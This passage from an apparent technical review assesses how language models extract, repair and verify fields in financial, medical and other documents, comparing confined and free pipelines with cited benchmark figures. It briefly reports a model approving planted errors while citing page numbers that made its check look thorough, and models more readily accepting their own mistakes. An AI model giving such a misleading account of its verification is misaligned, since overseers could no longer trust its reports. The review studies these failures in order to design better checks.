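It is tempting to use a single label for how extraction went, whether to believe the value, and what to do next. Zhang and colleagues come close to this when they write that the status labels "explicitly surface uncertainty". PARSE_ERROR does reveal a problem, but OK reveals nothing about whether the number is right. These invented cases show how the three can come apart:

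| Field | How extraction went | Is the value believable? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, ten times last year's | OK | Doubtful | Review |
| Total assets, matches the sum of its parts | OK | Yes | Accept |
| Total debt, matches its note, but a large loan depends on it | OK | Yes | Review |
| A minor item that nobody uses | MISSING | No value to judge | Leave empty |

FinReporting's results show that a field's next step can vary while the extraction stays the same. The six checking models in the US test sent very different shares of fields to review, but all had the same filled rate, and their accuracy was either 90.0% or 90.2%.

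Mushkani, Bérard and Koseki (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Constraint Checking in Construction Documents*, describe a program that keeps separate outputs for these purposes. It checks building drawings and specifications against rules, such as whether a drawing that a note refers to exists. A model extracts the facts, and each fact has one of four states: verified, violated, missing or uncertain. If the model returns nothing for a required fact, code adds the fact as missing. The program then produces three outputs:

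- **The rule result.** Any violated fact gives DOES NOT MEET. Failing that, any missing fact gives MISSING INFORMATION, and any uncertain one gives UNCERTAIN. The result is MEETS only if every required fact is verified.
- **Trace completeness.** The trace is the record of the facts and sources behind the result. It is complete if every required fact is present and has a source, and none is uncertain.
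- **The review action.** A case goes to a person if the result is MISSING INFORMATION or UNCERTAIN, if any fact has low confidence, or if any fact lacks a source.

If the model finds a violation and cites a source, but with low confidence, the result stays DOES NOT MEET and the case also goes to a person. With one combined label, NEEDS REVIEW might overwrite DOES NOT MEET, and the reviewer would no longer see the program's finding. Separating missing facts from uncertain ones also lets an organisation send them to different queues, because someone may need to request a document for a missing fact, while an uncertain fact calls for a closer look at the existing material.

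The design is more convincing than the test results. Mushkani and colleagues ran the program on 160 tasks from 29 construction projects, using versions of Gemini 3 and GPT-5.6. They couldn't evaluate the traces because the models' answers in this test didn't link each finding to a source. Without those links, an answer that listed no defects counted as MEETS in most types of task. This is the empty-cell problem again, since there may be no defects or the model may have missed them. On average, the program passed between 41% and 52% of the cases that experts had judged as failing, depending on the projects and on which images the models received.

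### Labels on calculated figures

Software often uses extracted values to calculate others, and a label is easily lost in the calculation. Free cash flow, for example, is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital spending, such as purchases of buildings and machines. The invented company from the previous section had an operating cash flow of 1,284 million, so if its capital spending was 420 million, its free cash flow was 864 million.

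The parser failed to read the operating cash flow, and the model repaired it. If the repair used last year's figure of 1,097, free cash flow comes out as 677. Both figures are then 187 too low, which is an error of 15% in operating cash flow and 22% in free cash flow. If the software labels the result OK because the subtraction worked, nobody can see that it depends on the model's repair.

The result therefore needs a label based on its inputs. One workable rule adds the label REPAIRED to FinReporting's four and uses the first of these conditions that applies:

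1. If any input has no accepted value, for example because it is waiting for review, the result is empty and its label is MISSING.
2. If any input is a repair that no person has confirmed, the label is REPAIRED.
3. Otherwise, the label is OK.

Each formula needs a rule, set in advance, for inputs marked NOT_APPLICABLE. The formula can either treat such an input as zero or return NOT_APPLICABLE. The table assumes that capital spending counts as zero if it doesn't apply.

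| Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Label of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,284 (OK) | 420 (OK) | 864 | OK |
| 1,284 (correct repair) | 420 (OK) | 864 | REPAIRED |
| 1,097 (wrong repair) | 420 (OK) | 677 | REPAIRED |
| 1,284 (OK) | Waiting for review | None | MISSING |
| 1,284 (OK) | NOT_APPLICABLE | 1,284 | OK |

The last two rows show why the software has to distinguish a missing value from one that doesn't apply. If it treated missing capital spending as zero, it would report a free cash flow of 1,284 instead of 864, which is almost 50% too high.

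This order differs from the one in the construction checker, where a violated fact takes precedence over a missing one because one broken requirement fails a rule, whatever the missing facts turn out to be. Here a missing value takes precedence because a subtraction needs both numbers.

The rule can become too cautious when a calculation has many inputs. If a random 10% of inputs are repairs, about 65% of figures based on ten inputs will be labelled REPAIRED (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Readers will soon ignore a label that appears on most figures. Storing the names of the repaired inputs with each result helps a reviewer confirm one operating cash flow and clear every figure that depends on it.

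### What OK leaves open

An OK label means only that the parser returned a value. In FinReporting's US test, 95.6% of fields had a value, but accuracy on hand-labelled fields was 90.2%. Even if every empty field counted as an error, about 5% of fields would still contain a wrong value. In Japan and China, accuracy was higher than the filled rate, so empty fields can't all have counted as errors, and the true US share of wrong values is probably higher than 5%.

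The Japanese results also suggest that reviewers may have seen few of these errors. Of the 180 fields, 28 were empty and 28 went to review. If these were the same 28 fields, reviewers saw no filled values, even though accuracy was only 88.4%.

The label OK doesn't give the probability that a field is correct, and the error rate among fields marked OK varies. Accuracy was 82.1% on the Chinese PDFs, where most of the filled fields presumably also had the label OK. An organisation can estimate the error rate for each label by checking a sample by hand, but it needs a separate sample for each type of document. Even then, every field marked OK gets the same estimate, whether the parser copied a tagged number or guessed the column in a badly broken table. A reviewer needs a score for each field to decide which of those fields to check first.

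## How well do language models repair and check extracted text?

FinReporting's model repairs failed fields and checks the values that the parser returned. Accuracy figures for a whole pipeline combine the two jobs, but researchers have also tested each separately, mostly on material other than financial fields. Models repair badly damaged text well but can introduce errors into text that was already correct. They seem to check values far more reliably when given one value and one passage than when given a whole spreadsheet.

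### Repairing scanned text

Most of the evidence on repair comes from OCR post-correction, in which a model corrects text that software has read from scanned pages. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between four teams. The test had 740 passages from English, French and German newspapers and books printed between the 17th and 20th centuries. The systems received the text and details such as the date, but not the page image.

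To score a system, the organisers compared its output with a hand-checked transcription, character by character:

error rate = (S + D + I) / (H + S + D + I)

Here H is the number of matching characters, S the number of wrong ones, D the number missing and I the number of extra ones. A second measure, the preference score, is the average over all passages, where each passage scores +1 if the correction improved it, −1 if it made it worse and 0 otherwise.

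The winning system, from the National Library of France and Mistral AI, cut the error rate from 2.26% to 0.50% and had a preference score of 0.90. The team trained a 24-billion-parameter model on historical documents and then on about 10,000 example corrections. The British Library's team, which only prompted existing models, reached an error rate of 1.06% and a preference score of 0.70.

For the German books, the organisers blurred or otherwise degraded some of the page images before running OCR, which shows how the benefit depends on the quality of the input:

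| Added noise | Error rate before | Error rate after, best system | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40% | 0.29% | 28% |
| Light | 2.40% | 0.54% | 78% |
| Heavier | 5.46% | 0.82% | 85% |

Even the best system could improve nearly clean text only slightly, and a weaker one could make it worse. One team prompted the small model Qwen3-8B without training it, and the error rate on the French passages rose from 1.76% to 1.85%. The model's preference score was 0.595, meaning it improved many more passages than it worsened, but the improvements were small and the damage to the other passages outweighed them.

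How well models correct extracted text also depends on its language. In *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents*, Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 200 English and 200 Finnish passages. GPT-4o reduced the character error rate by an average of 58.1% in English but only 11.9% in Finnish. Five of the six open models improved the English text, by 7% to 39%, but all six made the Finnish text worse, and none of them officially supported Finnish. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

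Some of the damage came from modernised spelling. Old Finnish texts often have "w" where modern Finnish has "v", and GPT-4o tended to write the modern form. Kanerva and colleagues ignored such changes in their scores. Counting them as errors would have reduced the English improvement to 34.9% and turned the Finnish one into a loss of 10.1%. In an extraction pipeline, an evidence check that searches for the exact wording would reject a modernised name.

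The largest losses appear in *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues, 2026). The test used 15 documents or parts of documents, all Spanish academic publications about the Visigoths. Qwen3-8B received the extracted text one paragraph at a time, with instructions to correct errors and change nothing else. The table gives the share of characters that were right before and after this step:

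| Source of the text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 98.7% | 82.8% |
| Docling with Tesseract OCR | 89.1% | 78.8% |
| Docling with EasyOCR | 85.4% | 74.6% |
| PyMuPDF (embedded text only) | 84.1% | 56.0% |
| Docling (embedded text only) | 83.4% | 77.1% |

On three clean scans, Marker's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 51.7% after post-correction. Such a large drop suggests that the model left out or added long stretches of text. The only gains were small improvements in word accuracy for two of the pipelines on pages with several columns. Post-correction can therefore ruin good text, but we can't conclude that it usually does, because this was a small test of one small model, which also did badly on French in the competition.

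All three tests measure prose, which is easier to repair than numbers. One English passage has "pi&ure" for "picture", and no other word fits. If OCR turns 1,284 into 1,234, both numbers are plausible, and the model can recover the right one only from the page image, a total or another mention of the figure. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), a benchmark for extraction from noisy documents, warns that a stronger model can't recover information lost at an earlier stage, and that a low average error rate can hide mistakes in the values that matter. The competition's scoring also ignored punctuation, so losing the parentheses around a negative amount would not have affected the score.

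### Why it helps to repair only failed fields

These results support the rule that the model may replace a value only if the parser has failed. Let e be the share of values that are wrong, r the share of wrong values that the model fixes, and h the share of right values that it spoils. Letting the model overwrite any value improves the data only if

e × r > (1 − e) × h, or equivalently e > h / (r + h).

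If r is 50% and h is 1%, as in the earlier example with 1,000 fields, the model fixes as many errors as it introduces when about 2% of the values are wrong. On cleaner data, it introduces more errors than it fixes.

A field labelled MISSING has no correct value for a language model to overwrite, so the only risk is that the model fills it with a wrong one. Wu and colleagues found that, in the satellite records, the rule-based extractor failed by returning nothing, while the language models returned plausible but wrong values.

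The number that matters is therefore how often a repair is right, which OCR tests don't measure because they count characters. *AtomCite*, the work on wrong page citations, comes closer to measuring it. In a test on naturally occurring errors, models from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families changed or removed 97–99% of 1,909 wrong citations. But when they proposed a new page, it was right only 51–59% of the time. They also changed or removed 5–12% of 450 correct citations.

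Most of the citations in that test were wrong, so changing them made sense. In a set of 1,000 with only 20 errors, models with the same rates would act on nearly all 20 and alter 52 to 118 correct citations. These models were much better at noticing a problem than at fixing it, which is a good reason to let them escalate a value they doubt but not overwrite it.

### Sending back only the field that failed

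If code can tell which field is wrong, the pipeline can prompt the model to extract only that field again. The laser-physics system in *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* does this when a field fails the range or list-length check.

This targeted re-extraction limits over-correction because the model can't change fields that passed. The paper doesn't measure the correction loop's effect. It reports that average F1 rose from 64.7% to 70.4%, but that compares two ways of prompting.

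The checks also seem too loose to catch the misplaced decimal points that motivated them. The published schema allows any layer width from 0 to 30 nanometres, so it accepts 0.38 instead of 3.8. Checking the length of a list doesn't help either, because moving a decimal point doesn't change it. A narrower range might catch 0.38, but the model also gave 13.0 as 1.3, which could be a normal width for another layer.

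The winning team in the OCR competition measured the effect of a similar loop. A judge flagged suspicious corrections and the model could retry up to three times, which reduced the share of flagged passages from 42% to 6%. That drop is hard to interpret because a retry may pass the judge's check without being right, as happened with Nandula's financial questions. The team also reported that its whole post-processing stage, which included sending heavily changed documents to a larger model, cut the error rate by 27% on validation data. So the loop probably helped, but by much less than the drop in flags suggests.

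Surrounding text helps a model correct errors. Kanerva and colleagues split long texts into passages and measured how well Llama-3.1-70B corrected the ten words on each side of a break. It reduced errors by 29.1% just before the break but by only 9.8% just after it, where it couldn't see the preceding text. Including the previous passage raised the reduction after the break to about 21%. A request to repair one field should therefore include the surrounding text, which for a table means at least the column headings and the statement of units.

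### Finding planted errors

Researchers can test how well a model checks data by deliberately adding errors to correct data and counting how many the model finds. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*. After extracting data from 10 documents for a review of planning policies and health, they entered wrong publication dates, listed the same policy objective for every document, swapped the contents of columns and rows, and inserted four random sentences.

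Claude found 2 of the 39 errors. It approved nine of the ten wrong dates, all seven wrong objectives and every swapped entry. It cited page numbers for the swapped entries and for two of the random sentences, which made it look as if Claude had checked them carefully.

An evidence check would have exposed the swapped rows, whose text came from other documents, but not the swapped columns.

The task was also hard. Each prompt covered five PDFs, a spreadsheet, the review's protocol and instructions, and Stewart-Evans and colleagues deliberately didn't optimise the prompt. Their result is a reason to be wary of asking a model to "check this spreadsheet", but it is weak evidence about how well a current model would compare one field with one passage.

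Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, tested this narrower task. Their system reads sentences about who may do what in a computer system, such as which staff may see a patient's record, and turns them into formal rules. To check a rule, code writes it out in plain English, and Qwen3.8-27B judges whether the source sentence states it. The model also sees the two preceding sentences, but only to work out words such as "he". These are the results on 650 planted errors:

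| Planted error | Cases | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Permission and prohibition swapped | 120 | 100% |
| Wrong response to an event | 50 | 100% |
| Wrong resource | 120 | 98.3% |
| Wrong person or role | 120 | 95.0% |
| Resource too broad | 120 | 90.8% |
| Wrong action | 120 | 86.7% |

Overall, the model found 94.6% of the errors and flagged only 2.3% of 610 correct permissions. It flagged 25.9% of 58 supposedly correct obligations, but many of the flagged ones seem to have been real mistakes in the reference data.

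This result is much better than the 2 out of 39. The better model and the smaller task must each explain part of the difference, but nobody has run both models on both tasks, so it isn't possible to say how much each contributed.

Real errors were harder to find than planted ones. Habib and colleagues also ran the check on their system's own output for 714 sentences, 31 of which had errors. The model and five fixed rules together sent 75 sentences to review, including 26 of the 31 with errors. In 18 of the 31, the system had failed to record a permission or duty as a rule, so the model had nothing to judge, but the check still caught 17 of these, mainly through the fixed rules. It caught 9 of the other 13 (69%).

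The gap makes sense given how the team made the planted errors. In most types of planted error, the wrong name shared no word with the original and didn't appear in the sentence. The real errors that went undetected stayed close to the sentence's wording, and three of them only left out a condition. Extracting last year's figure instead of this year's is the same kind of error. Some newer tests try to be more realistic. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), for example, starts from mistakes that experts have seen in financial documents, and joins paragraphs from distant parts of a document to make contradictions harder to spot.

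A count of errors found also means little without a count of false alarms. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) planted single errors in the financial statements of large US companies and asked models whether the figures were consistent. The main test had 62 altered sets of statements and 43 clean ones. In nine of the 14 complete runs, the model flagged 95–100% of the clean statements. Such a checker finds nearly every error but is useless because it flags nearly everything. DeepSeek-Chat similarly sent every field to review in FinReporting's US test.

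In one run, a model found every planted error and flagged no clean statements. When Panda rounded the figures, as real reports do, the same model found 79% of the errors. Rounding can hide a small error completely, so some of the missed errors may have been impossible to detect.

The false alarms probably result largely from the instructions. The prompt listed relationships to check, such as whether parts add up to a total. A model that follows the list literally can flag a statement that leaves out some of the parts. Code is better suited to the addition, and it can use nested totals to help locate a mistake, as *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) points out. The model is more useful for judging whether a mismatched total has a legitimate explanation.

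### Does seeing the parser's value bias the model?

A pipeline can ask a model whether the parser's value is right, or it can ask for the value without showing the parser's answer and let code compare the two. Suppose that, in the earlier cash flow example, the parser itself had picked last year's figure, 1,097. If the pipeline shows the model this number, the model may find it on the correct line and answer KEEP without checking the column heading. A model asked only for the 2025 operating cash flow has to choose a column itself.

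People's judgments are pulled toward numbers they have already seen, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*, and language models show something similar. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight models graded texts with and without a low score from an earlier evaluation in the prompt. Over 185,271 valid responses, the earlier score lowered the grades of seven of the eight models. The effect ranged from negligible to fairly large (0.09 to 0.71 standard deviations). In a related test with GPT-4.1, a warning in the prompt brought the average loss of accuracy to zero, give or take about five percentage points.

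The effect may well be smaller in extraction, because grading requires judgement and reading a printed number does not. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research that found models with low confidence to be susceptible to anchoring even when they are accurate. Anchoring may therefore be a greater risk for a figure in a badly broken table, where checking matters most, than for a clearly printed total, which would be fairly safe.

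The wording of the question can also affect how a model checks a value. *SVSR* (2026), a study of reasoning about images and text, compared two ways of checking an answer. Models were more accurate overall when they solved the problem again, but they were strongly inclined to confirm the answer. Their verdicts were more balanced when they tried to show that the answer led to a contradiction. This suggests asking the model what on the page would make a field's value wrong, although nobody seems to have tested that on extracted data.

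Models are also worse at catching their own mistakes than other models' mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, without being told which model had written them. In 122,364 judgements, each model was more likely to accept an error it had made itself. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models are also more likely to accept errors from their own model family, and more generally from models that write similar solutions.

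An advantage of letting fixed rules extract the values is that the model checking them has no errors of its own to approve. This advantage disappears once the model repairs a value. If a second model call checks the repair, it makes sense to use a model from another family.

A second reading that never sees the parser's value can't be anchored to it, but it can still repeat the parser's mistake if both start from the same faulty text. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* reports an experiment in which models received only the extracted text of Office files and answered questions about it, such as the total due on an invoice. Where the extraction was wrong, every model gave the wrong answer in all ten trials, and none questioned it, even when a total was a thousand times too high. Claude Opus 5.5 checked that total against the individual items, but the extraction had inflated those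 as well, so the sum matched. Every model answered correctly every time when given a clean version of the text.

The second reading should therefore start from the page image or the original file, not from the parser's text. Using a different model helps less if it is given the same input. When Habib and colleagues repeated their check with gpt-oss-20b, it found 24 of the 31 real errors. Qwen3.8-27B had found 26, and the two together found 27.

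None of these experiments compares the two ways of asking on the same set of document fields, so the benefit of hiding the parser's value is plausible but unmeasured. Hiding it also creates more work, because the model has to extract every field again and code has to recognise that "1,284 million" and "1,284,000,000" are the same amount.

When the two readings differ, a vote among several models could settle the matter without a person. The laser-physics team took the most common answer for each field from 12 models. Precision, the share of returned values that were right, rose to 84.0%, compared with 82.2% for the best single model. But F1 was slightly lower, at 81.5% against 83.4%, partly because the vote discarded correct values that only one model had found. Voting on each field separately also combined materials from one model's answer with proportions from another's. On a balance sheet,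 a vote might similarly take total assets from the consolidated accounts and total debt from the parent company's.

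## Are confined pipelines more accurate than unconfined ones?

Three head-to-head tests don't show that confining a model makes extraction more accurate overall. One found small gains, one found mixed results, and one produced a perfect score to which the model contributed nothing. There is better evidence that confined pipelines tend to let fewer wrong results through, but they also hold back more correct ones.

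### FinReporting's results in three countries

Zhang and colleagues collected annual filings from 30 companies in each of the US, Japan and China. They used 20 companies per country to develop the rules and held back the other 10. They compared FinReporting, using GPT-4o as the checking model, against what they call a naive language-model pipeline.

The *filled rate* is the share of fields with any value, right or wrong. The *conflict rate* is the share of fields that go to human review because the model's output conflicts with the parser's or lacks evidence. *Accuracy* is the share of values that match labels checked by financial experts.

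| Country | Measure | Naive pipeline | FinReporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Filled rate | 94.44% | 95.56% |
| US | Conflict rate | 5.56% | 15.56% |
| US | Accuracy | 89.38% | 90.23% |
| Japan | Filled rate | 84.44% | 84.44% |
| Japan | Conflict rate | 15.56% | 15.56% |
| Japan | Accuracy | 88.36% | 88.36% |
| China | Filled rate | 63.33% | 63.33% |
| China | Conflict rate | 26.67% | 40.56% |
| China | Accuracy | 78.15% | 82.11% |

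All the filled rates and conflict rates are multiples of 1/180, and ten companies with 18 fields each make 180 fields. The figures therefore probably cover only the ten held-out companies per country, although Zhang and colleagues don't say so. If so, the number of filled fields in the US rose from 170 to 172. Nothing changed in Japan. In China, accuracy rose by four points, while the number of fields sent to review rose from 48 to 73.

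The accuracy figures are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues computed them "over the reviewed fields", which probably means the fields that experts labelled. It can't mean the fields sent to review, because there were 28 of those in the US and no whole number out of 28 gives 90.23%. But no whole number out of the 180 labelled fields gives 90.23% either. If each accuracy is a simple share of at most 180 fields, rather than an average over companies, the two US figures must have different denominators, and so must the two Chinese ones. The two pipelines may then have been scored on different sets of fields. If the scoring left out some of the fields that went to a person, escalating difficult fields would raise accuracy without correcting anything.

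The Chinese gain could also be due to chance. With 180 fields, an accuracy near 80% has a margin of error of about six points.

It isn't clear how much freedom the model had in the naive pipeline. In Japan and China, that pipeline filled exactly as many fields as FinReporting, which suggests that both start from the same parser. If so, the experiment compares two ways of checking a parser's output and provides little evidence about a model that reads the whole filing by itself. The paper also reports no result for the parser alone.

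A second experiment used six different checking models on the US filings. The filled rate was 95.56% with every model. The other results, from the cheapest model to the most expensive, were:

| Model | Cost (US$) | Accuracy | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 1.47 | 90.00% | 8.89% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 2.41 | 90.23% | 100.00% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7.27 | 90.23% | 12.78% |
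| GPT-5 mini | 17.77 | 90.23% | 15.00% |
| GPT-4o | 34.04 | 90.00% | 15.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.96 | 90.23% | 8.89% |

The models differ in accuracy by at most 0.23 points. GPT-4o's own accuracy differs by the same amount between the two tables, so we can't tell from this gap which model is better. The simplest explanation is that the parser did nearly all the extraction on US filings and the models rarely changed a value.

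DeepSeek-Chat flagged every field and had the same accuracy as GPT-5.2, which flagged 16. If people had corrected the flagged fields before scoring, DeepSeek-Chat's accuracy should have been close to 100%. The accuracy figures therefore seem to describe the values before human review, and don't reflect how much work the pipeline leaves for people.

### Fewer false acceptances in medical billing

Hölter and colleagues tested their billing prototype on 36 synthetic cases with 83 billed items. Claude Fable 5 drafted the cases and two of the researchers edited them. Four open models ran under three conditions:

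- In the full system, code checks the rules, and the model judges whether the notes support each item.
- In the reduced system, the model does the same job without the catalogue's list of details that the notes must contain.
- In the single-prompt condition, the model gets the notes, the bill and the entire catalogue, and decides everything itself.

Of the 36 bills, 27 should get a result other than SUPPORTED. A *false acceptance* is a SUPPORTED result for one of those 27. The table shows the number of correct outcomes out of 36, with false acceptances in brackets.

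| Model | Full system | Reduced system | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 28 (0) | 31 (2) | 35 (0) |
| MedGemma 27B | 22 (5) | 20 (10) | 19 (14) |
| Qwen3-14B | 33 (0) | 31 (3) | 32 (2) |
| Qwen3-4B | 28 (1) | 32 (1) | 32 (0) |
| Total out of 144 | 111 (6) | 114 (16) | 118 (16) |

The full system was more accurate than the single prompt for two models and less accurate for the other two. It made more mistakes in total, 33 against 26, but only 6 were false acceptances, compared with 16 for the single prompt. In most of its other mistakes, the full system held up a good bill or gave the wrong reason for not accepting a bad one.

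MedGemma accounts for most of the reduction in false acceptances. For the other three models combined, the full system made 19 mistakes with one false acceptance, and the single prompt made 9 mistakes with two false acceptances. On this small test, confinement helped the worst-performing model most and made the better models somewhat less accurate.

The list of required details also helped. In 14 items, the notes lacked a required detail, and the four models together recognised this in 44 of 56 judgements with the list and 29 of 56 without it. However, the single prompt also contained the list and still led to 16 false acceptances, as many as the reduced system. The full system's low number of false acceptances seems to have required both the list and the separate judgement of each item.

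The evidence check explains some of the lost accuracy. In one case, the notes stated explicitly that no examination had taken place. Gemma 4 correctly reported a contradiction but didn't quote the sentence, so the outcome for the bill was NOT_EVALUABLE instead of NOT_SUPPORTED. In the reduced system, the same model supplied the quotation and the outcome was right. The check blocked 21 verdicts, 19 of which were right. It can therefore account for at most 19 of the 63 wrong outcomes in the full and reduced systems, so most had other causes.

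Each model ran only once, and the catalogue had just 14 billing codes in two editions, which fit easily into a prompt. The single prompt might do much worse with a real catalogue.

### Why CLAIRE has a perfect score

Keerthana and Gupta generated 500 records from templates, 100 for each of five types of healthcare form, then copied the set and inserted errors into the copy. They presented each record in both sets with four versions of the form, including one with reworded labels and one with a different layout. Six programs filled in each version, for a total of 24,000 attempts. An attempt succeeded only if every field was right and no rule violation remained.

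| Program | Success on clean records | Success on corrupted records |
|---|---|---|
| Matches field identifiers exactly | 0.389 | 0.263 |
| Matches visible labels | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Uses the schema in a single step | 0.518 | 0.350 |
| CLAIRE without the schema | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| CLAIRE without the validator | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Full CLAIRE | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Removing the validator made no difference on clean records but halved success on the corrupted set. The effect on records with errors was larger, because two of the five form types in the corrupted set had no inserted errors. If all records of those two types succeeded, as they did in the clean set, success on the other three types was about 17%.

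We should expect a perfect score on this test. Keerthana and Gupta chose errors that their rules could detect, such as reversed dates and invalid provider numbers. They also stored the correct values in the record, so the program only had to look up the answer after detecting an error. Fixed rules determined every action, so the validator had no model errors to catch.

The test is useful because it shows that the code does what its developers wrote it to do. But the 24,000 attempts are much weaker evidence than they seem, because a fixed program that corrects one reversed date will correct a hundred others generated from the same template.

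In a separate test, the small models Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B matched values to fields themselves. Even with the schema and the stored corrections, Qwen2.5-1.5B succeeded in only 81% of attempts on clean records and 90% on corrupted ones, and Qwen2.5-7B in only 65% and 84%. Keerthana and Gupta compare these results with CLAIRE's 100%, but this sets code without a model against models without CLAIRE's safeguards. Testing confinement would have required applying the validator to forms the models had filled in.

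The researchers also simulated how CLAIRE would route cases to staff. When they removed the stored corrections from some records, CLAIRE blocked every case that it could no longer fix. But it also marked 48.2% of the error-free cases for focused review. The estimated saving of 150 to 166 seconds per case is based on assumed working times, such as 18 seconds to enter a field by hand, not on observations of staff.

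### Rules alone, a model alone, or both

Raj (2026), in *Plant Memory*, includes the parser-only result that FinReporting lacks. The system extracts facts from maintenance records, which are full of abbreviations such as "brg chng" for a bearing change. Raj tested it on 400 synthetic work orders from a rice plant. The model was gpt-oss-120b with low reasoning effort. The table gives accuracy in percent:

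| Field | Rules alone | Model alone | Rules with a confined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 96.2 | 87.2 | 96.2 |
| Type of failure | 88.9 | 55.4 | 88.9 |
| Action taken | 93.0 | 92.5 | 95.0 |
| Symptom | 59.7 | 53.5 | 61.1 |

The confined model may fill certain empty fields. If its value for a field differs from the rule's, the rule's value stays but gets a lower confidence score and moves up the review queue. The model filled 17 empty action and symptom fields, 13 of them correctly.

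In an earlier version, the model could overrule the rules. It often took the label "Preventive" on a work order literally, even when the text described a real failure, and so removed 99 failures from the data. The system's accuracy on questions about likely causes fell from 82.1% to 75.0%, a difference of only two answers out of 28, but the 99 lost failures are a clear example of over-correction.

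The rules had a large advantage here, because Raj wrote their vocabulary alongside the program that generated the test data. Such an advantage can disappear when the formatting changes. In the satellite project, Wu and colleagues wrote a rule-based extractor that had an F1 of 1.000 on the text it was designed for. When they changed table separators, date formats and headings, its F1 fell to 0.126. The two language models scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on every version of the text.

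Letting a model correct freely can work well if the first extraction is poor. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), a second model received the document and the first model's values and could change any of them. The share of values matching the reference rose from 73.3% to 80.5%, and on difficult cases from 61.1% to 76.6%. These gains fit the break-even rule in the previous section, because more than a quarter of the first model's values didn't match the reference.

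Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, measured the two rates behind that rule for financial question answering. They divided each answer into the facts it had to state. When three open models checked and revised their own answers freely, they fixed 8.1% of the missing or wrong facts and damaged 6.7% of the correct ones. At these rates, revision improves accuracy only if more than about 45% of the facts are missing or wrong at the start (6.7 / (8.1 + 6.7)).

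Guo and colleagues then restricted the revision. Their system first estimates whether an answer is worth repairing. If it is, the model gets a specific check and a pointer to the relevant passage, and may only add a fact or replace a small part of the answer. Recovery rose to 14.6% and damage fell to 2.1%. The restricted version beat free revision in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. This is the best evidence that confinement can improve accuracy, although the models revised their own written answers rather than a parser's fields.

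Whether a model or fixed code finds the faults also matters. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) tested repairs to formal descriptions of logic and planning problems. When a model diagnosed the faults, repairs broke 11.8% of the descriptions that had been correct (1,006 of 8,559). When fixed code diagnosed them, repairs broke 1.3% (110 of 8,528). A pipeline that uses the parser's status label to determine which fields the model may repair likewise relies on fixed code to find faults.

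### What evidence checks cost

The billing test is too small to show how many correct results an evidence check typically blocks. Gun (2026) studied this in *From Prompt to Variable*, using 12,398 risk sections from US companies' annual reports. Four open models listed the risks, current or past economic shocks, and expected future shocks in each section. Each item needed a verbatim quotation.

The original pipeline rejected a model's entire response if one quotation failed a check, and only 77.6% of sections had accepted responses from all four models. Gun applied the same checks to the stored responses but accepted each of the three lists (current shocks, past shocks and risks) separately. With this change, 98.6% of sections had usable data on current and past shocks. In one response about the chipmaker Skyworks, 4 of 32 quotations about risks failed because the text ran across bullet points,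 so the original rule also discarded the two lists of shocks, which had passed.

Such losses can distort an analysis. The strict rule kept only 61% of the pre-2010 sections with substantial text, so the remaining data tilted towards recent reports. An analyst who treated the rejected responses as "no shock" would undercount shocks, especially in the early years.

Two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, detected no loss of quality in the recovered records compared with the others, though the sample was too small to rule out a drop of ten points. Under a strict definition, they accepted only 25–32% of the records in either group. All of these records had quotations that passed, and the judges found that nearly all the quotations supported the event. Many records failed for other reasons, such as a wrong label or a description of only a possible effect on the company.

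Many failed quotations differ from the source only in formatting. Gun cites a companion study in which 50.6% of quotations matched exactly, and 95.6% matched when the software ignored differences in spacing, typography and capital letters. In *VERITYGATE* (2026), a checker also rejected correct numbers because 2400.0 and 2400.00 were different strings. Software can avoid most of these rejections by converting both strings to a common format before comparing them.

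The check also has to search the text the quotations came from. Wang reports that about 246,000 of the stored quotations on plants and animals came from fact boxes that the later test didn't search. These could account for up to 46% of the quotations that seemed not to match.

Looser matching has its own risks. Gun's pipeline replaces some unmatched quotations with a similar passage from the source. In the companion study, two readers examined 100 replacements made under stricter rules. They agreed that 74 kept the meaning and 7 changed it, and they disagreed or were unsure about the rest. If software replaces a quotation, it makes sense to recheck the value against the new passage.

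Wu and colleagues measured the benefit and the cost of such checks together. They planted 16 errors in fields that the satellite calculation uses, such as a limit of 56 g instead of 65 g. Without guardrails, the calculation would have run with 15 of them. They then compared three rules for accepting a value:

| Rule | Planted errors that got through | Correct configurations stopped |
|---|---|---|
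| The quotation passes or a second model agrees | 2 of 16 | 0 of 23 |
| The second model agrees | 0 of 16 | 0 of 23 |
| Neither check fails | 0 of 16 | 4 of 23 |

These figures exclude a further check against the measurement files, which stopped the two errors that remained under the first rule. Agreement between models looks best here, but all the text came from one series of tests, and two models can make the same mistake.

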